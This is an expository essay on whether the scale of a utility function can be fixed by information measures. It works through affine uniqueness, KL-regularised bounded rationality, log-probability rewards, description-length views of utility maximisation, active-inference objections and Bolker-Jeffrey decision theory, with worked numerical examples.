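# Can utility functions be grounded in information measures without an arbitrary choice of scale?

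## What does a utility function leave undetermined, and when does it matter?

In decision theory and economics, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that an agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility (the probability-weighted average of these numbers). The agent's preferences determine the order of the numbers and the ratios of the gaps between them, but the zero point and the size of the unit are conventions.

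Probability has no such freedom of scale, since a certain event always has probability 1. Information theory measures information by logarithms of probabilities, so it starts from the same fixed point. This has led writers in several fields to tie utility to probability or information. Some treat utility as the logarithm of a probability, as a ratio of two measures, or as a rank among alternatives. Others infer it from the log-odds of a noisy choice (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that the agent picks one option over another), or treat it as something an agent trades against bits. If one of these ties held, the scale of utility would be discovered rather than chosen. The idea conflicts with the view that probabilities and utilities are "orthogonal concepts", which *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) lists among the widespread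 beliefs that expected utility theory has fostered.

### What preferences fix

At the start of the twentieth century, ordinalists such as the economist Vilfredo Pareto held that choices reveal only an order of preference. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, illustrates their point with a person who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8. On that view, the advice to maximise expected utility is empty, because which gamble has the highest expected utility often depends on which numbers one uses. Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than an order. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

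Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness) and must not rank them in a circle (transitivity). If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C must be better than B and some other mixture worse (continuity). Replacing one branch of a lottery with something at least as good must not make the lottery worse (independence). Only the final probabilities of the rewards may matter, however many stages the lottery has (reduction). The preferences meet all these conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. If u is one such function, any other has the form ku + m with k > 0, which is called a positive affine transformation of u.

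Suppose an agent prefers c to b and b to a, and finds b exactly as good as an even gamble between a and c. We can freely choose u(a) = 0 and u(b) = 1, but these choices then determine u(c). The gamble's utility is half of 0 plus half of u(c), which must equal 1, so u(c) = 2. If the agent were instead indifferent between b and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of c and a three-in-four chance of a, u(c) would be 4.

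Utilities of 10, 30 and 50 for a, b and c represent the same preferences between b and gambles on a and c, at any odds, as utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Half of 10 plus half of 50 is 30, so b still has the same expected utility as the even gamble. More generally, a gamble that yields c with probability p and otherwise a has an expected utility of 2p on the 0–1–2 scale and 10 + 40p on the 10–30–50 scale, and on both it beats b exactly when p exceeds one half. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 keep the order but describe a different agent, who values the even gamble at 1.5 and takes it over b.

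Replacing u by an affine transformation ku + m, with k > 0, preserves the agent's ranking of gambles, because the probabilities in a gamble sum to 1 and so every expected utility E becomes kE + m. *Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015) gives a short proof that no other transformation does. If the agent strictly prefers outcome x to outcome y, then for any outcome z between them, the agent is indifferent between z and some mixture of x and y. The weight on x in that mixture is λ = (u(z) − u(y)) / (u(x) − u(y)). The agent's preferences determine λ, so any other function v that represents them must yield the same λ. Solving for v(z) gives ku(z) + m, where k = (v(x) − v(y)) / (u(x) − u(y)), and the same method covers outcomes better than x or worse than y. In the example, with c as x and a as y, λ = 1/2, k = 40/2 = 20 and m = 10.

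Everyday temperature scales work the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 degrees Celsius is 68, so the second temperature is "twice as warm" only in Celsius. But the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30 on both scales. Likewise, c has twice the utility of b on the 0–1–2 scale and five thirds of it on the 10–30–50 scale, but the step from a to b equals the step from b to c on both. For this reason, the forum post *Terminology suggestion* recommends saying "degrees utility" instead of "utils", which sounds like an amount of stuff that one can add or double.

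One commenter on the post objected that decision theorists add utilities all the time, since an expected utility is a sum. The reply was that the weights in that sum add up to 1. The constant m therefore appears once in a weighted average, as it does in any single utility, but twice in an unweighted sum of two utilities. On the 0–1–2 scale, u(a) + u(c) equals u(c). On the 10–30–50 scale, the same sum is 60 and exceeds u(c), which is 50, although nothing about the agent has changed.

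An unstated zero can cause an error even when the arithmetic is correct. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* gives vanilla ice cream a utility of 3 and chocolate 8, so a 50% chance of chocolate, worth 4, is better than vanilla for certain. Adding 4 to every utility preserves this preference, but adding it only to the two stated utilities seems to reverse it, because the gamble is then worth 6 and vanilla 7. The utility of getting no ice cream must also rise, from 0 to 4, which makes the gamble worth 8.

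In *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, Suppes and Winet derive utility from comparisons between utility differences instead of gambles, such as whether the step from a to b exceeds the step from b to c. Their measure is also unique only up to a linear transformation. Temperature, by contrast, has an absolute zero from thermodynamics, and *Terminology suggestion* notes that natural units can even give it an absolute scale. The proposals that tie utility to information are attempts to find a comparable zero or scale for preference.

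### Where the scale has effects

The scale of a utility function doesn't affect the choices of a single agent who chooses by expected utility, provided the outcomes already include everything the agent cares about. Scale matters when utility is combined with a quantity from outside the function. The best-known case is adding several agents' utilities, where multiplying one agent's numbers by 20 leaves that agent's preferences unchanged but gives them twenty times the weight in the total. Scale also matters in machine learning when a system adjusts itself in proportion to its reward (the number that training teaches it to increase), because multiplying the reward by 20 makes each adjustment twenty times as large.

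Subtracting utility for the effort of getting information has the same effect. Suppose the agent can choose either b for certain or an even gamble between a and c, and can learn the gamble's outcome before choosing. Without that information, either option is worth u(b). With it, the agent takes the gamble when the outcome is c and b otherwise, for an average of 1.5 on the 0–1–2 scale and 40 on the 10–30–50 scale. The information is therefore worth 0.5 on the first scale and 10 on the second. If a modeller subtracts one unit of utility for the effort of learning the outcome, the agent stays ignorant on the first scale and investigates on the second.

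This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem. The two answers differ only because the fee stayed at 1 while everything else was scaled by 20. If effort were one of the outcomes, the agent's attitudes to gambles would also fix the utility of effort, and the fee would grow by the same factor.

*Making Information More Valuable* (2022) proves more generally that multiplying an agent's utility by k raises the value of information, without reducing how much of it the agent acquires, if and only if k is at least 1. The agent remains exactly as sensitive to news as before, and only the stakes grow. A change in wealth can have this effect. If an agent's utility from wealth w is −exp(−αw), with α a positive constant, changing its initial wealth multiplies all its utilities by a common factor, which is larger when the agent is poorer. The paper concludes that such an agent values information more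 when poorer.

Noisy choice is the case closest to information theory. Many models let an agent pick each option x with a probability proportional to q(x) × exp(u(x)/τ), where q(x) is the probability of choosing x if utility had no influence, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. With equal reference probabilities q and τ = 1, the utilities 0, 1 and 2 lead the agent to choose a, b and c about 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. Multiplying these utilities by 20 and adding 10 gives 10, 30 and 50. At the same temperature, the agent then chooses c practically always, and b about twice in a billion choices. Raising τ to 20 restores the original probabilities exactly. The added 10 has no effect at any temperature, because it multiplies all three weights by the same factor, which cancels. Noisy choice therefore depends on the unit of utility but not on its zero. *An axiomatic formalization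 of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) shows that the noise vanishes as τ falls towards zero. In that limit the agent always picks the best option, and the scale of utility again has no effect on the choice.

### Bits, nats and the price of a nat

The surprisal of an event is minus the logarithm of its probability. It is 0 for a certain event and rises as the event becomes less likely. Logarithms to base 2 give surprisal in bits, and natural logarithms, to base e, give it in nats. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, Weaver considers a sender who is equally free to choose among 16 messages. He calculates that this situation involves 4 bits, because 16 is 2 to the fourth power. Each message has a probability of 1/16, so its surprisal is also 4 bits.

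Entropy is the expected surprisal of a distribution. If a, b and c have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, their surprisals are 2, 2 and 1 bits, and the entropy is the weighted average, 1.5 bits.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is the expected logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probabilities to the second's, with the expectation taken under the first. Suppose an agent habitually reaches a, b and c with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and shifts to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The ratios of new to old probabilities are 1/2, 1 and 2, their base-2 logarithms are −1, 0 and 1, and the average under the new probabilities is 1/4 of a bit. If the agent instead makes c certain, the divergence is 2 bits, which is the surprisal of c under the old habit. The order of the distributions matters, since the divergence of the habit from certainty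 of c is infinite. This is because the habit gives probability 1/2 to a, which is impossible when c is certain.

Surprisal, entropy and divergence have a natural zero, as length does, and only their unit is conventional. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and converting from nats to bits multiplies all three by that factor, so the choice of unit makes no substantive difference.

The rate at which utility exchanges for information is a separate question. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) describes an actor that starts from a prior policy and maximises expected utility minus τ times the KL divergence from that policy, so τ is the utility subtracted per nat of divergence. The optimal policy is the noisy-choice formula given earlier, with the prior policy as q and the same τ. When τ is zero, the actor simply maximises utility, and as τ goes to infinity,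 its policy approaches the prior.

For example, shifting the probabilities from 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 to 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 requires a quarter of a bit of information, or 0.173 nats. On the 0–1–2 scale, the shift raises expected utility by 0.5, from 0.75 to 1.25. If the agent deducts one unit of utility per nat, the deduction is 0.173 and the net gain is 0.327. Expressing the same rate per bit changes it to 0.693 units, but the deduction is still 0.173. At ten units per nat, the deduction is 1.73, which is more than the gain. On the 10–30–50 scale, however, the gain is 10, so the shift is worthwhile even at ten units per nat.

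Behaviour therefore depends on u divided by τ, and a temperature has no meaning until someone states the units of u. In the example that opens their paper, Ortega and colleagues restrict utilities to the interval from 0 to 1 before introducing the temperature. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) has a theorem showing that if the temperature changes while the choice probabilities and the reference distribution stay the same, the utility function has to change with it. An observer who sees only how often the agent picks each option cannot tell strong preferences with a high temperature from weak preferences with a low one.

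### Four conditions for a non-arbitrary scale

An equation with utility on one side and bits on the other is therefore not enough to ground the scale of utility. First, the proposal's result should not change when somebody rescales u. A recipe that puts utilities of 0, 1 and 2 into an exponential and reports the resulting probabilities fails this test. Rescaling the utilities to 10, 30 and 50 gives different probabilities, so the result still depends on the unit chosen at the start.

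To avoid an arbitrary choice of scale, the grounding should also leave no free constant. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) gives axioms that link gains in utility to probabilities. The axioms determine the form of the link, but the conversion factor between utility and information can be any strictly positive constant, so someone still has to choose its value.

Nobody should pick the reference distribution by hand either, because the choice changes the measurement. The probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 diverge by 0.25 bits from the habit described above but by only 0.085 bits from a uniform distribution. Declaring the uniform distribution neutral does not help much, because it depends on how the options are listed. If we divide c into "c on a weekday" and "c at the weekend", a uniform reference over the longer list gives c a probability of one half instead of one third. A reference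 based on the agent's observed habits, or on frequencies in its surroundings, is better, though one then has to explain why those facts and no others should set the scale.

Finally, the new numbers must preserve the agent's attitudes to gambles, so by the uniqueness theorem they must be a positive affine transformation of the old. The agent with utilities 0, 1 and 2 is indifferent between b and the even gamble, while the agent with 0, 1 and 3 prefers the gamble. A method that uses only the order of the outcomes assigns both agents the same numbers, so it misrepresents the preferences of at least one of them.

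Some of these conditions are easy to satisfy together. Setting the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 turns both 0, 1, 2 and 10, 30, 50 into 0, 1/2, 1, needs no reference distribution and leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. But the 1 is stipulated, like the hundred degrees between freezing and boiling water, and the numbers for b and c shrink if an outcome better than c is added. This scaling also doesn't determine how much utility a nat is worth. Preferences between gambles are the same on every permissible scale, so that value must come from some further fact about the agent, such as how often it errs or how much utility it loses by deliberating.

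## Can utility be defined as the logarithm of a probability?

The most direct way to tie utility to probability is to make an event's desirability depend only on its probability. In *A conversion between utility and information*, Ortega and Braun (2010) set out three requirements for such a measure and proved that only the logarithm of probability meets them. They call the measure a "reward" and reserve "utility" for the average reward per step of a sequence.

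The reward of an event x given that y has happened, written r(x|y), must meet three requirements. It must be a real number. Rewards must add up along a chain of events, so that the reward of x and y together equals the reward of y plus the reward of x given y. Finally, one event must have a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable. Ortega and Braun illustrate additivity with drinking coffee and eating a croissant, whose combined reward must equal the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant given the coffee. Two coffees need not be worth twice as much as one, because the reward of the second is conditional on having had the first.

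The link between probability and desirability is the contentious part. Ortega and Braun motivate it with an observer watching a system with no explicit goal. The system's dynamics make some histories more likely than others, and the observer may say the system prefers the more likely ones. The corresponding advice for agent designers is to make the desired histories more probable.

### Why only a logarithm works

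Two events with the same probability must have the same reward, because any difference in reward would require a difference in probability. The reward is therefore some function g of probability alone, and g rises with probability.

A chain of n events, each with probability p given the ones before it, has probability pⁿ. By additivity, its reward is n times g(p), so g(pⁿ) = n g(p). If the events are certain, p = 1 and g(1) = n g(1), which holds for every n only if g(1) = 0. All less probable events then have negative rewards.

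This is enough to compare any event with a coin toss. An event with probability 1/10 is less probable than three heads in a row (1/8) but more probable than four (1/16), so g(1/10) lies between 3 and 4 times g(1/2). A chain of ten such events is less probable than 33 heads in a row but more probable than 34, which narrows the ratio to between 3.3 and 3.4. A chain of a hundred narrows it to between 3.32 and 3.33. The ratio of the logarithms, log(1/10)/log(1/2), or about 3.322, lies within all these bounds. Since longer chains shrink the interval as far as we like, g(1/10)/g(1/2) must equal the ratio of the logarithms.

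The same argument works for any two probabilities p and q, so g(p)/g(q) = log p/log q. Therefore g(p)/log p has the same value k for every p, which gives r(x|y) = k log Pr(x|y). The constant k is positive because rewards and logarithms of probabilities are both negative.

Ortega and Braun call k an arbitrary constant that only determines the units. By convention, they set it to 1 and use natural logarithms, so the reward of an event is minus its surprisal in nats, about −0.69 for heads and −2.30 for the one-in-ten event. Setting k to 20 multiplies both rewards by 20, and they still meet all three requirements. The derivation fixes the zero point, which is the reward of an event that is certain, but not the unit.

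No reward can exceed 0, so the reward of the croissant given the coffee is at most 0, and adding the croissant can never raise the coffee drinker's total. We can see that the drinker likes croissants only by comparing the reward of coffee with a croissant to that of coffee without one.

### From utilities to probabilities

Ortega and Braun also prove a theorem in the opposite direction, which starts from any list of utilities and constructs matching probabilities. In terms of the temperature τ (they write α for 1/τ), the reward of an outcome with utility u is u/τ − ln Z, where Z is the sum of exp(u/τ) over all outcomes. The probability of each outcome is exp(u/τ)/Z, which is the noisy-choice formula with equal reference probabilities. Each positive τ gives a different distribution.

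johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the same construction. The logarithm of a probability can obviously serve as a utility. Conversely, any utility function on a finite set of outcomes corresponds to a whole family of distributions, one for each temperature. The table shows two members of the family for utilities of 0, 1 and 2, with surprisals in bits.

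| Outcome | Utility | Probability, τ = 1 | Log-probability (nats) | Surprisal (bits) | Probability, τ = 1/2 | Log-probability (nats) | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.090 | −2.41 | 3.47 | 0.016 | −4.14 | 5.98 |
| b | 1 | 0.245 | −1.41 | 2.03 | 0.117 | −2.14 | 3.09 |
| c | 2 | 0.665 | −0.41 | 0.59 | 0.867 | −0.14 | 0.21 |

The logarithms of the two distributions express the same preferences, although the probabilities are quite different. At τ = 1, the average of −2.41 and −0.41 is −1.41, so the agent is indifferent between b and an even gamble on a and c. At τ = 1/2, the average of −4.14 and −0.14 is −2.14, so the agent is again indifferent. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which doubles every gap between the log-probabilities.

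The agent's preferences rule out some distributions, because the indifference requires the probability of b to be the geometric mean of the other two. Probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 would also work, but 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 would not. The agent's attitudes to gambles give no reason to choose one temperature over another among the distributions that remain.

The match also holds only for single outcomes. At τ = 1, the event "a or c" has a probability of 0.755 and a log-probability of −0.28, which is higher than the −0.41 of c alone. By Ortega and Braun's measure, "a or c" is therefore more desirable than c, although a is the worst outcome and any gamble between a and c has a lower expected utility than c. An event that covers several outcomes is always at least as probable as each of them, whereas its expected utility lies between theirs. (Replacing a single probability distribution with a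 ratio of two measures is one way round this.)

### Utility maximisation as shorter description

johnswentworth uses the construction to redescribe what a utility maximiser does. An efficient code uses short strings for common messages, as Morse code does with a single dot for E and four symbols for Q. If a distribution M2 gives a state the probability P, the best code for M2 uses −log₂ P bits for that state, which is its surprisal. When we build M2 from a utility function, good states get short descriptions and bad states get long ones. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the expected length of the description.

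In his example of building a house, suppose M2 assigns a high probability to a plot having a house on it. Its code uses few bits for a plot with a house and many for a plot with a pile of lumber, so building a house from the lumber shortens the description. With the utilities 0, 1 and 2 and τ = 1, the even gamble between a and c takes an average of 2.03 bits, the same as b, while c takes 0.59.

An outcome with a short description in this sense need not be simple. Sonata Green, a commenter on the post, asked about someone who wants a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible. There are more ways to arrange many holes than few, so the walls this person prefers would seem to need longer descriptions. johnswentworth replied that the elaborate walls will indeed have long codes, but that one can give the smooth walls even longer codes. The utility function determines which descriptions are short,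 so brevity can't serve as independent evidence of what is good.

If M1 is the distribution of outcomes that results from the agent's choice, the expected description length is H(M1) + KL(M1‖M2), the entropy of M1 plus its divergence from M2. The next table gives both terms in bits for four possible distributions M1, with M2 at τ = 1.

| Result of the choice (M1) | Entropy | KL(M1‖M2) | Expected description length |
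|---|---|---|---|
| c for certain | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| a, b and c with the probabilities in M2 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| b for certain | 0 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| an even gamble between a and c | 1 | 1.03 | 2.03 |

In johnswentworth's post, M2 comes first in the divergence. Leon Lang noted in a review in the comments that this order seems to be backwards. With M2 first, getting c for certain would have an infinite divergence, so the agent's favourite result would count as infinitely bad.

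johnswentworth suggests that we can read the optimisation as making the world look like M2. The table shows that this isn't generally what a utility maximiser does. Reproducing M2 exactly takes 1.20 bits, and making c certain takes half as many. An anonymous commenter made this point, observing that an agent with complete control would simply pick the best outcome and reduce the entropy to zero. johnswentworth replied that the divergence still determines which outcome the agent picks.

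His reading does hold when the agent can't change the entropy, and he describes how to arrange this in any problem by adding variables to the description. Suppose somebody always tosses a coin, and the agent decides only whether the coin settles the outcome. If the description of the world includes the toss, b, c and the gamble each have an entropy of 1 bit. Under M2, heads and tails are equally likely whatever the outcome, which adds 1 bit to every description. The divergences are now 2.03 bits for both b and the gamble and 0.59 for c, so divergence alone ranks the options correctly. Without the toss, the divergences would be 1.03 bits for the gamble and 2.03 for b, which would rank the gamble above b.

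### Utilities with no upper limit

A probability cannot exceed 1, so its logarithm cannot exceed 0, and some state must have the shortest description. Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that many familiar utility functions have no upper bound. Someone who values pleasure minus pain, or an agent that values paperclips, can always imagine a far better state.

Rohin Shah replied that more paperclips require a bigger world, which takes more bits to describe before anyone optimises it. If only 10 paperclips are possible, describing the unoptimised world might take 100 bits and describing the best world 1 bit. If 10¹⁰⁰ are possible, the unoptimised world might take 10¹⁰¹ bits, while the best world still takes 1. This answers the objection for any finite limit, but not for a utility function with no limit.

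For that case, johnswentworth proposes an improper distribution, a set of weights with an infinite sum. Suppose each extra paperclip doubles the weight of a state. If the maximum is nine paperclips, describing a state with nine takes about 1 bit and describing a state with eight takes about 2. If the maximum is 99, those lengths are about 91 and 92 bits. As the maximum grows, both lengths go to infinity, but the difference stays at 1 bit. johnswentworth drops the infinite part that all states share and keeps only the differences.

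The calculation works with an improper distribution, but the log-weights no longer have a fixed zero because the weights have no finite total to set equal to 1. Any state can therefore serve as the reference point. The log-weights equal u/τ plus an arbitrary constant, which is the original utility function in different units.

Even an upper limit on utility doesn't always prevent the problem. If every whole number of paperclips has a utility of 1, the weights are all equal and their sum is infinite. johnswentworth uses this example to explain improper distributions, but it is also a counterexample to Ortega and Braun's theorem as they state it. They allow infinitely many outcomes as long as the utilities are bounded above, but the sum of exp(u/τ) must also be finite.

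### Large preferences and small savings

A commenter called localdeity questioned whether bits are any guide to how much an agent gains. In a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, an agent might hate a randomly chosen quarter (utility 0) and like the rest (utility 1). Specifying one state out of all of them takes 100 bits, and specifying one out of the liked states takes 99.58. Avoiding everything the agent hates therefore narrows the possibilities by less than half a bit.

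johnswentworth considers this a feature. The agent has a very large target, so its preferences are easy to satisfy and cost other agents little. He adds that compression, unlike utility, provides a meaningful sense in which a change is large or small.

This reply is right about the size of the target but not about the length of the description. In the code for M2, a hated state takes 1.44/τ bits more than a liked one. If all states are equally likely at first, moving to the liked ones shortens the average description by a quarter of that, or 0.36/τ bits. For the same agent and preferences, that is 0.36 bits at τ = 1 and 36 bits at τ = 0.01. The entropy falls by 0.42 bits in both cases, and the change in divergence accounts for the difference. Until someone chooses the temperature τ, description length is therefore no better than utility as an absolute measure of how much has changed.

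localdeity also argued that narrowing the possibilities is a poor guide to effort. Three people want to put ten heavy rocks into a wall of cubbyholes, one along the bottom row, one along the left column and one along the top row. Each of them wants one particular arrangement, but the top row takes the most work. johnswentworth answered that energy matters because the agent could have used it elsewhere, so the calculation should include what the same energy could have achieved in the rest of the world. localdeity was not convinced. The energy in a charged battery can turn one huge die or a thousand small ones, and the small dice have exponentially more arrangements to choose from for the same expenditure. johnswentworth's correction may well be needed, but it brings in a cost of energy that the probabilities of rock positions don't contain.

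### Does more probable mean more desired?

All of this assumes that desirability can follow probability. Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw discussed how action relates to utility in "Perception, Action, and Utility: The Tangled Skein", a chapter of *Principles of brain dynamics*. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) cites their 2012 work when it calls utility an apparent "apple of discord" between theories of intelligent agency. The dispute concerns active inference, the theory that agents act to bring about the observations they expect.

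Gershman (2019) points out in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* that a lack of basic goods may be highly probable for someone born into poverty, but that doesn't make it desirable. The same problem arises for an agent that assigns utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to outcomes *a*, *b* and *c*, but habitually ends up with *a* 50% of the time and with *b* and *c* 25% of the time each. If its utility were the logarithm of these frequencies, *a* would be its favourite outcome, even though it has the lowest utility.

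In *The utilitarian brain*, Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023) add cases in which people act for the sake of an improbable outcome. A student who expects to fail an exam may study anyway on the off chance of passing, and people have died for political causes they knew were hopeless. They also point out that a routine cancer test should avoid missed cancers even if that means more false alarms, although cancer is the less likely result. The cancer case is weaker than the others, because missed cancers are both rare and bad, as the log-probability view would predict, and the disagreement is only about how bad they are. The student, however, prefers the less probable result.

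Defenders can appeal to the assumption, described by Gershman, that natural selection has equipped us with a belief that bad states are improbable, because ancestors who spent much time in them were less likely to reproduce. The relevant probabilities are then the ones evolution built in, which may not match a person's present circumstances. Hemmatian and colleagues reply that a person's desires may still depart from such expectations, and that stretching the word "expectation" this far makes the theory almost untestable. The evolutionary defense also leaves the scale unsettled, because nobody has measured these inherited probabilities independently of what people want.

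One could instead take the probabilities to be the agent's own forecasts. In one of Ortega and Braun's examples, an agent predicts the tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. It starts by giving heads a probability of one half and revises its estimate as it counts the results. Its expected reward per toss rises from −0.69 towards −0.33 nats, which is minus the entropy of the coin. With a fair coin it could never do better than −0.69. The reward rises because the agent predicts better, whether or not it wants heads. Lang raised the corresponding problem for people, asking why they don't sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens, if all they do is predict the world. He suggested that they might start by predicting a desirable world and then change the real one to fit.

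In work on active inference, *A formal model of interpersonal inference* similarly treats an agent's prior beliefs about outcomes as its "goals or hopes". More recently, *Decision, Inference, and Information* defines utility as the logarithm of a preference distribution, which describes the observations an agent desires and is separate from its predictions of an action's results. The student can then give passing a high probability in the preference distribution and a low one in the predictions.

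This removes the counterexamples, but it also removes the independent source of probabilities. Gershman observes that if we may choose the probabilities to fit the utilities, the scheme is Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of maximising expected utility, in different notation. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* similarly notes that a utility weakened to something like a log-probability can explain arbitrary behaviour. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* derives its prior from the objective return of each outcome, using an exponential formula with an adjustable parameter. This parameter determines how far apart the log-probabilities lie.

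## Can two probability measures replace a utility function?

Log-probability utility ranks "a or c" above c alone because adding an outcome to an event can only make the event more probable. A ratio of two measures can rise or fall when an outcome is added, so it can behave like an average. We can write any expected utility over a finite list of outcomes as such a ratio.

Suppose each outcome x has a positive probability p(x). If some utilities are negative, add a constant that makes them all zero or more. Then divide every utility by the mean utility under p, so that the new mean is 1. Both steps are positive affine transformations, so the agent ranks gambles as before. Now let q(x) = p(x) × u(x). These numbers add up to the mean utility, which is 1, so q is a second probability distribution over the same outcomes. (It is unrelated to the reference distribution q in the noisy-choice formula.)

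Let P(A) and Q(A) be the totals of p and q over the outcomes in an event A. The expected utility given A is the sum of p(x)u(x) over A, divided by the sum of p(x) over A:

EU(A) = Q(A) / P(A)

Both terms are probabilities, so the ratio has no unit. The table applies this to three equally probable outcomes, first with utilities 0, 1 and 2 and then with 1 added to each.

| Event | P | Q from 0, 1, 2 | Q/P | Q from 1, 2, 3 | Q/P |
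|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| c | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| a or b | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| a or c | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| b or c | 2/3 | 1 | 3/2 | 5/6 | 5/4 |

The event "a or c" now has the same value as b and a lower value than c, as it should. A ratio of 1 means the event is as good as the agent's present prospects, and a ratio of 3/2 means it is 1.5 times as good.

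### What the ratio leaves arbitrary

The unit of utility has no effect on Q, because multiplying the utilities by 20 also multiplies their mean by 20, and dividing by the mean cancels the change. Q does depend on where the zero is set, so adding 1 to each utility changes q from (0, 1/3, 2/3) to (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), even though both sets of utilities rank all the events in the same order.

Any information measure that compares the two distributions changes too. The KL divergence of Q from P is about 0.46 nats with utilities of 0, 1 and 2, about 0.09 nats with 1, 2 and 3, and about 0.16 nats with 10, 30 and 50. Adding a large enough constant to the utilities brings Q as close to P as we like, so the same preferences are compatible with any positive divergence up to 0.46 nats. Setting the worst outcome's utility to 0 gives the maximum, but this is a stipulation, like setting the best outcome's utility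 to 1.

The form's unit also changes, because it measures everything relative to the agent's current expected utility. Suppose the agent with utilities 0, 1 and 2 learns that a will not happen. Conditioning both distributions on this gives b and c probabilities of 1/2 each under P, and 1/3 and 2/3 under Q. Their Q/P ratios fall from 1 and 2 to 2/3 and 4/3. The agent likes b and c as much as before, but its expected utility has risen by half, from 1 to 3/2, so each ratio has fallen by a third.

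Actions usually make some outcomes more likely without ruling any out. The formula still works in this case if we include the action in the description of what happens. Suppose "act and b" has a probability of 0.1, "act and c" 0.4, "don't act and b" 0.4, and "don't act and c" 0.1. Overall, b and c are equally likely, but given the action their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The action is then an event like any other, with its own P and Q, so the agent must assign probabilities to its own actions.

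### Preferences between propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory on this basis. In it, an agent has preferences between propositions, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I take the train", and assigns probabilities to the same propositions. The mathematician Ethan Bolker gave the theory axioms, and his *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) presented theorems on the existence and uniqueness of the utilities and probabilities.

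Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates the theory with the proposition "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The swim may or may not bring on cramp, and a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. The desirability of the swim is the average desirability of these possibilities, weighted by their probabilities given that the swim takes place. Bolker assumes that every proposition divides further in this way, so there are no final outcomes whose value doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs.

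Other theories require the agent to compare artificial gambles, such as one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather, even though no coin toss can do that. Jeffrey considered the main advantage of his theory to be that it needs no such gambles. In his theory, propositions keep the probabilities the agent already gives them.

Besides completeness, transitivity and a form of continuity, the theory has two axioms. One of them, averaging, applies when A and B cannot both be true. If A is better than B, "A or B" must rank strictly between them, and if they are equally good, "A or B" must be as good as each.

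Impartiality is an axiom about a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B are equally good, and C is better than both. If the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", A and B must be equally probable, because pairing C with the more probable of them would make C the less likely outcome of the pair. The axiom requires this test to give the same result for every C that is not exactly as good as A and B. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that this explanation relies on expected utility, which the axioms are supposed to establish, though he finds the same fault in the corresponding postulate of the statistician Leonard Savage. Jeffrey acknowledged that "the axiom is there because we need it", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*.

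Preferences between propositions can reveal something about belief. An agent might prefer c to b and b to a, but also prefer "a or b" to "a or c". This would be impossible if b and c were equally probable, because replacing b with the better c would improve the mixture. The agent must therefore consider c less probable than b. For example, if a, b and c have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, then "a or b" has an expected utility of 0.67 and "a or c" has one of 0.5.

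### How far the preferences fix the numbers

Bolker's existence theorem states that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a probability measure P and a second measure Q such that the agent prefers A to B exactly when Q(A)/P(A) is greater than Q(B)/P(B). This ratio is the desirability U. Q can be negative, so the utilities don't have to be made positive first.

According to the uniqueness theorem, another pair P′ and Q′ represents the same preferences if and only if there are constants α, β, γ and δ such that

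Q′ = αQ + βP

P′ = γQ + δP

where αδ − βγ is positive, P′ is positive for every proposition that the agent considers possible, and P′ is 1 for the proposition that is true whatever happens. Dividing the first line by the second gives the new desirability:

U′ = (αU + β) / (γU + δ)

This is a fractional linear transformation. It preserves the ranking because U′(A) − U′(B) equals (αδ − βγ)(U(A) − U(B)) divided by (γU(A) + δ)(γU(B) + δ). Every factor except U(A) − U(B) is positive, so the two differences have the same sign. When γ is 0, the probabilities do not change, δ is 1, and the formula reduces to αU + β. Any other value of γ changes both probability and desirability.

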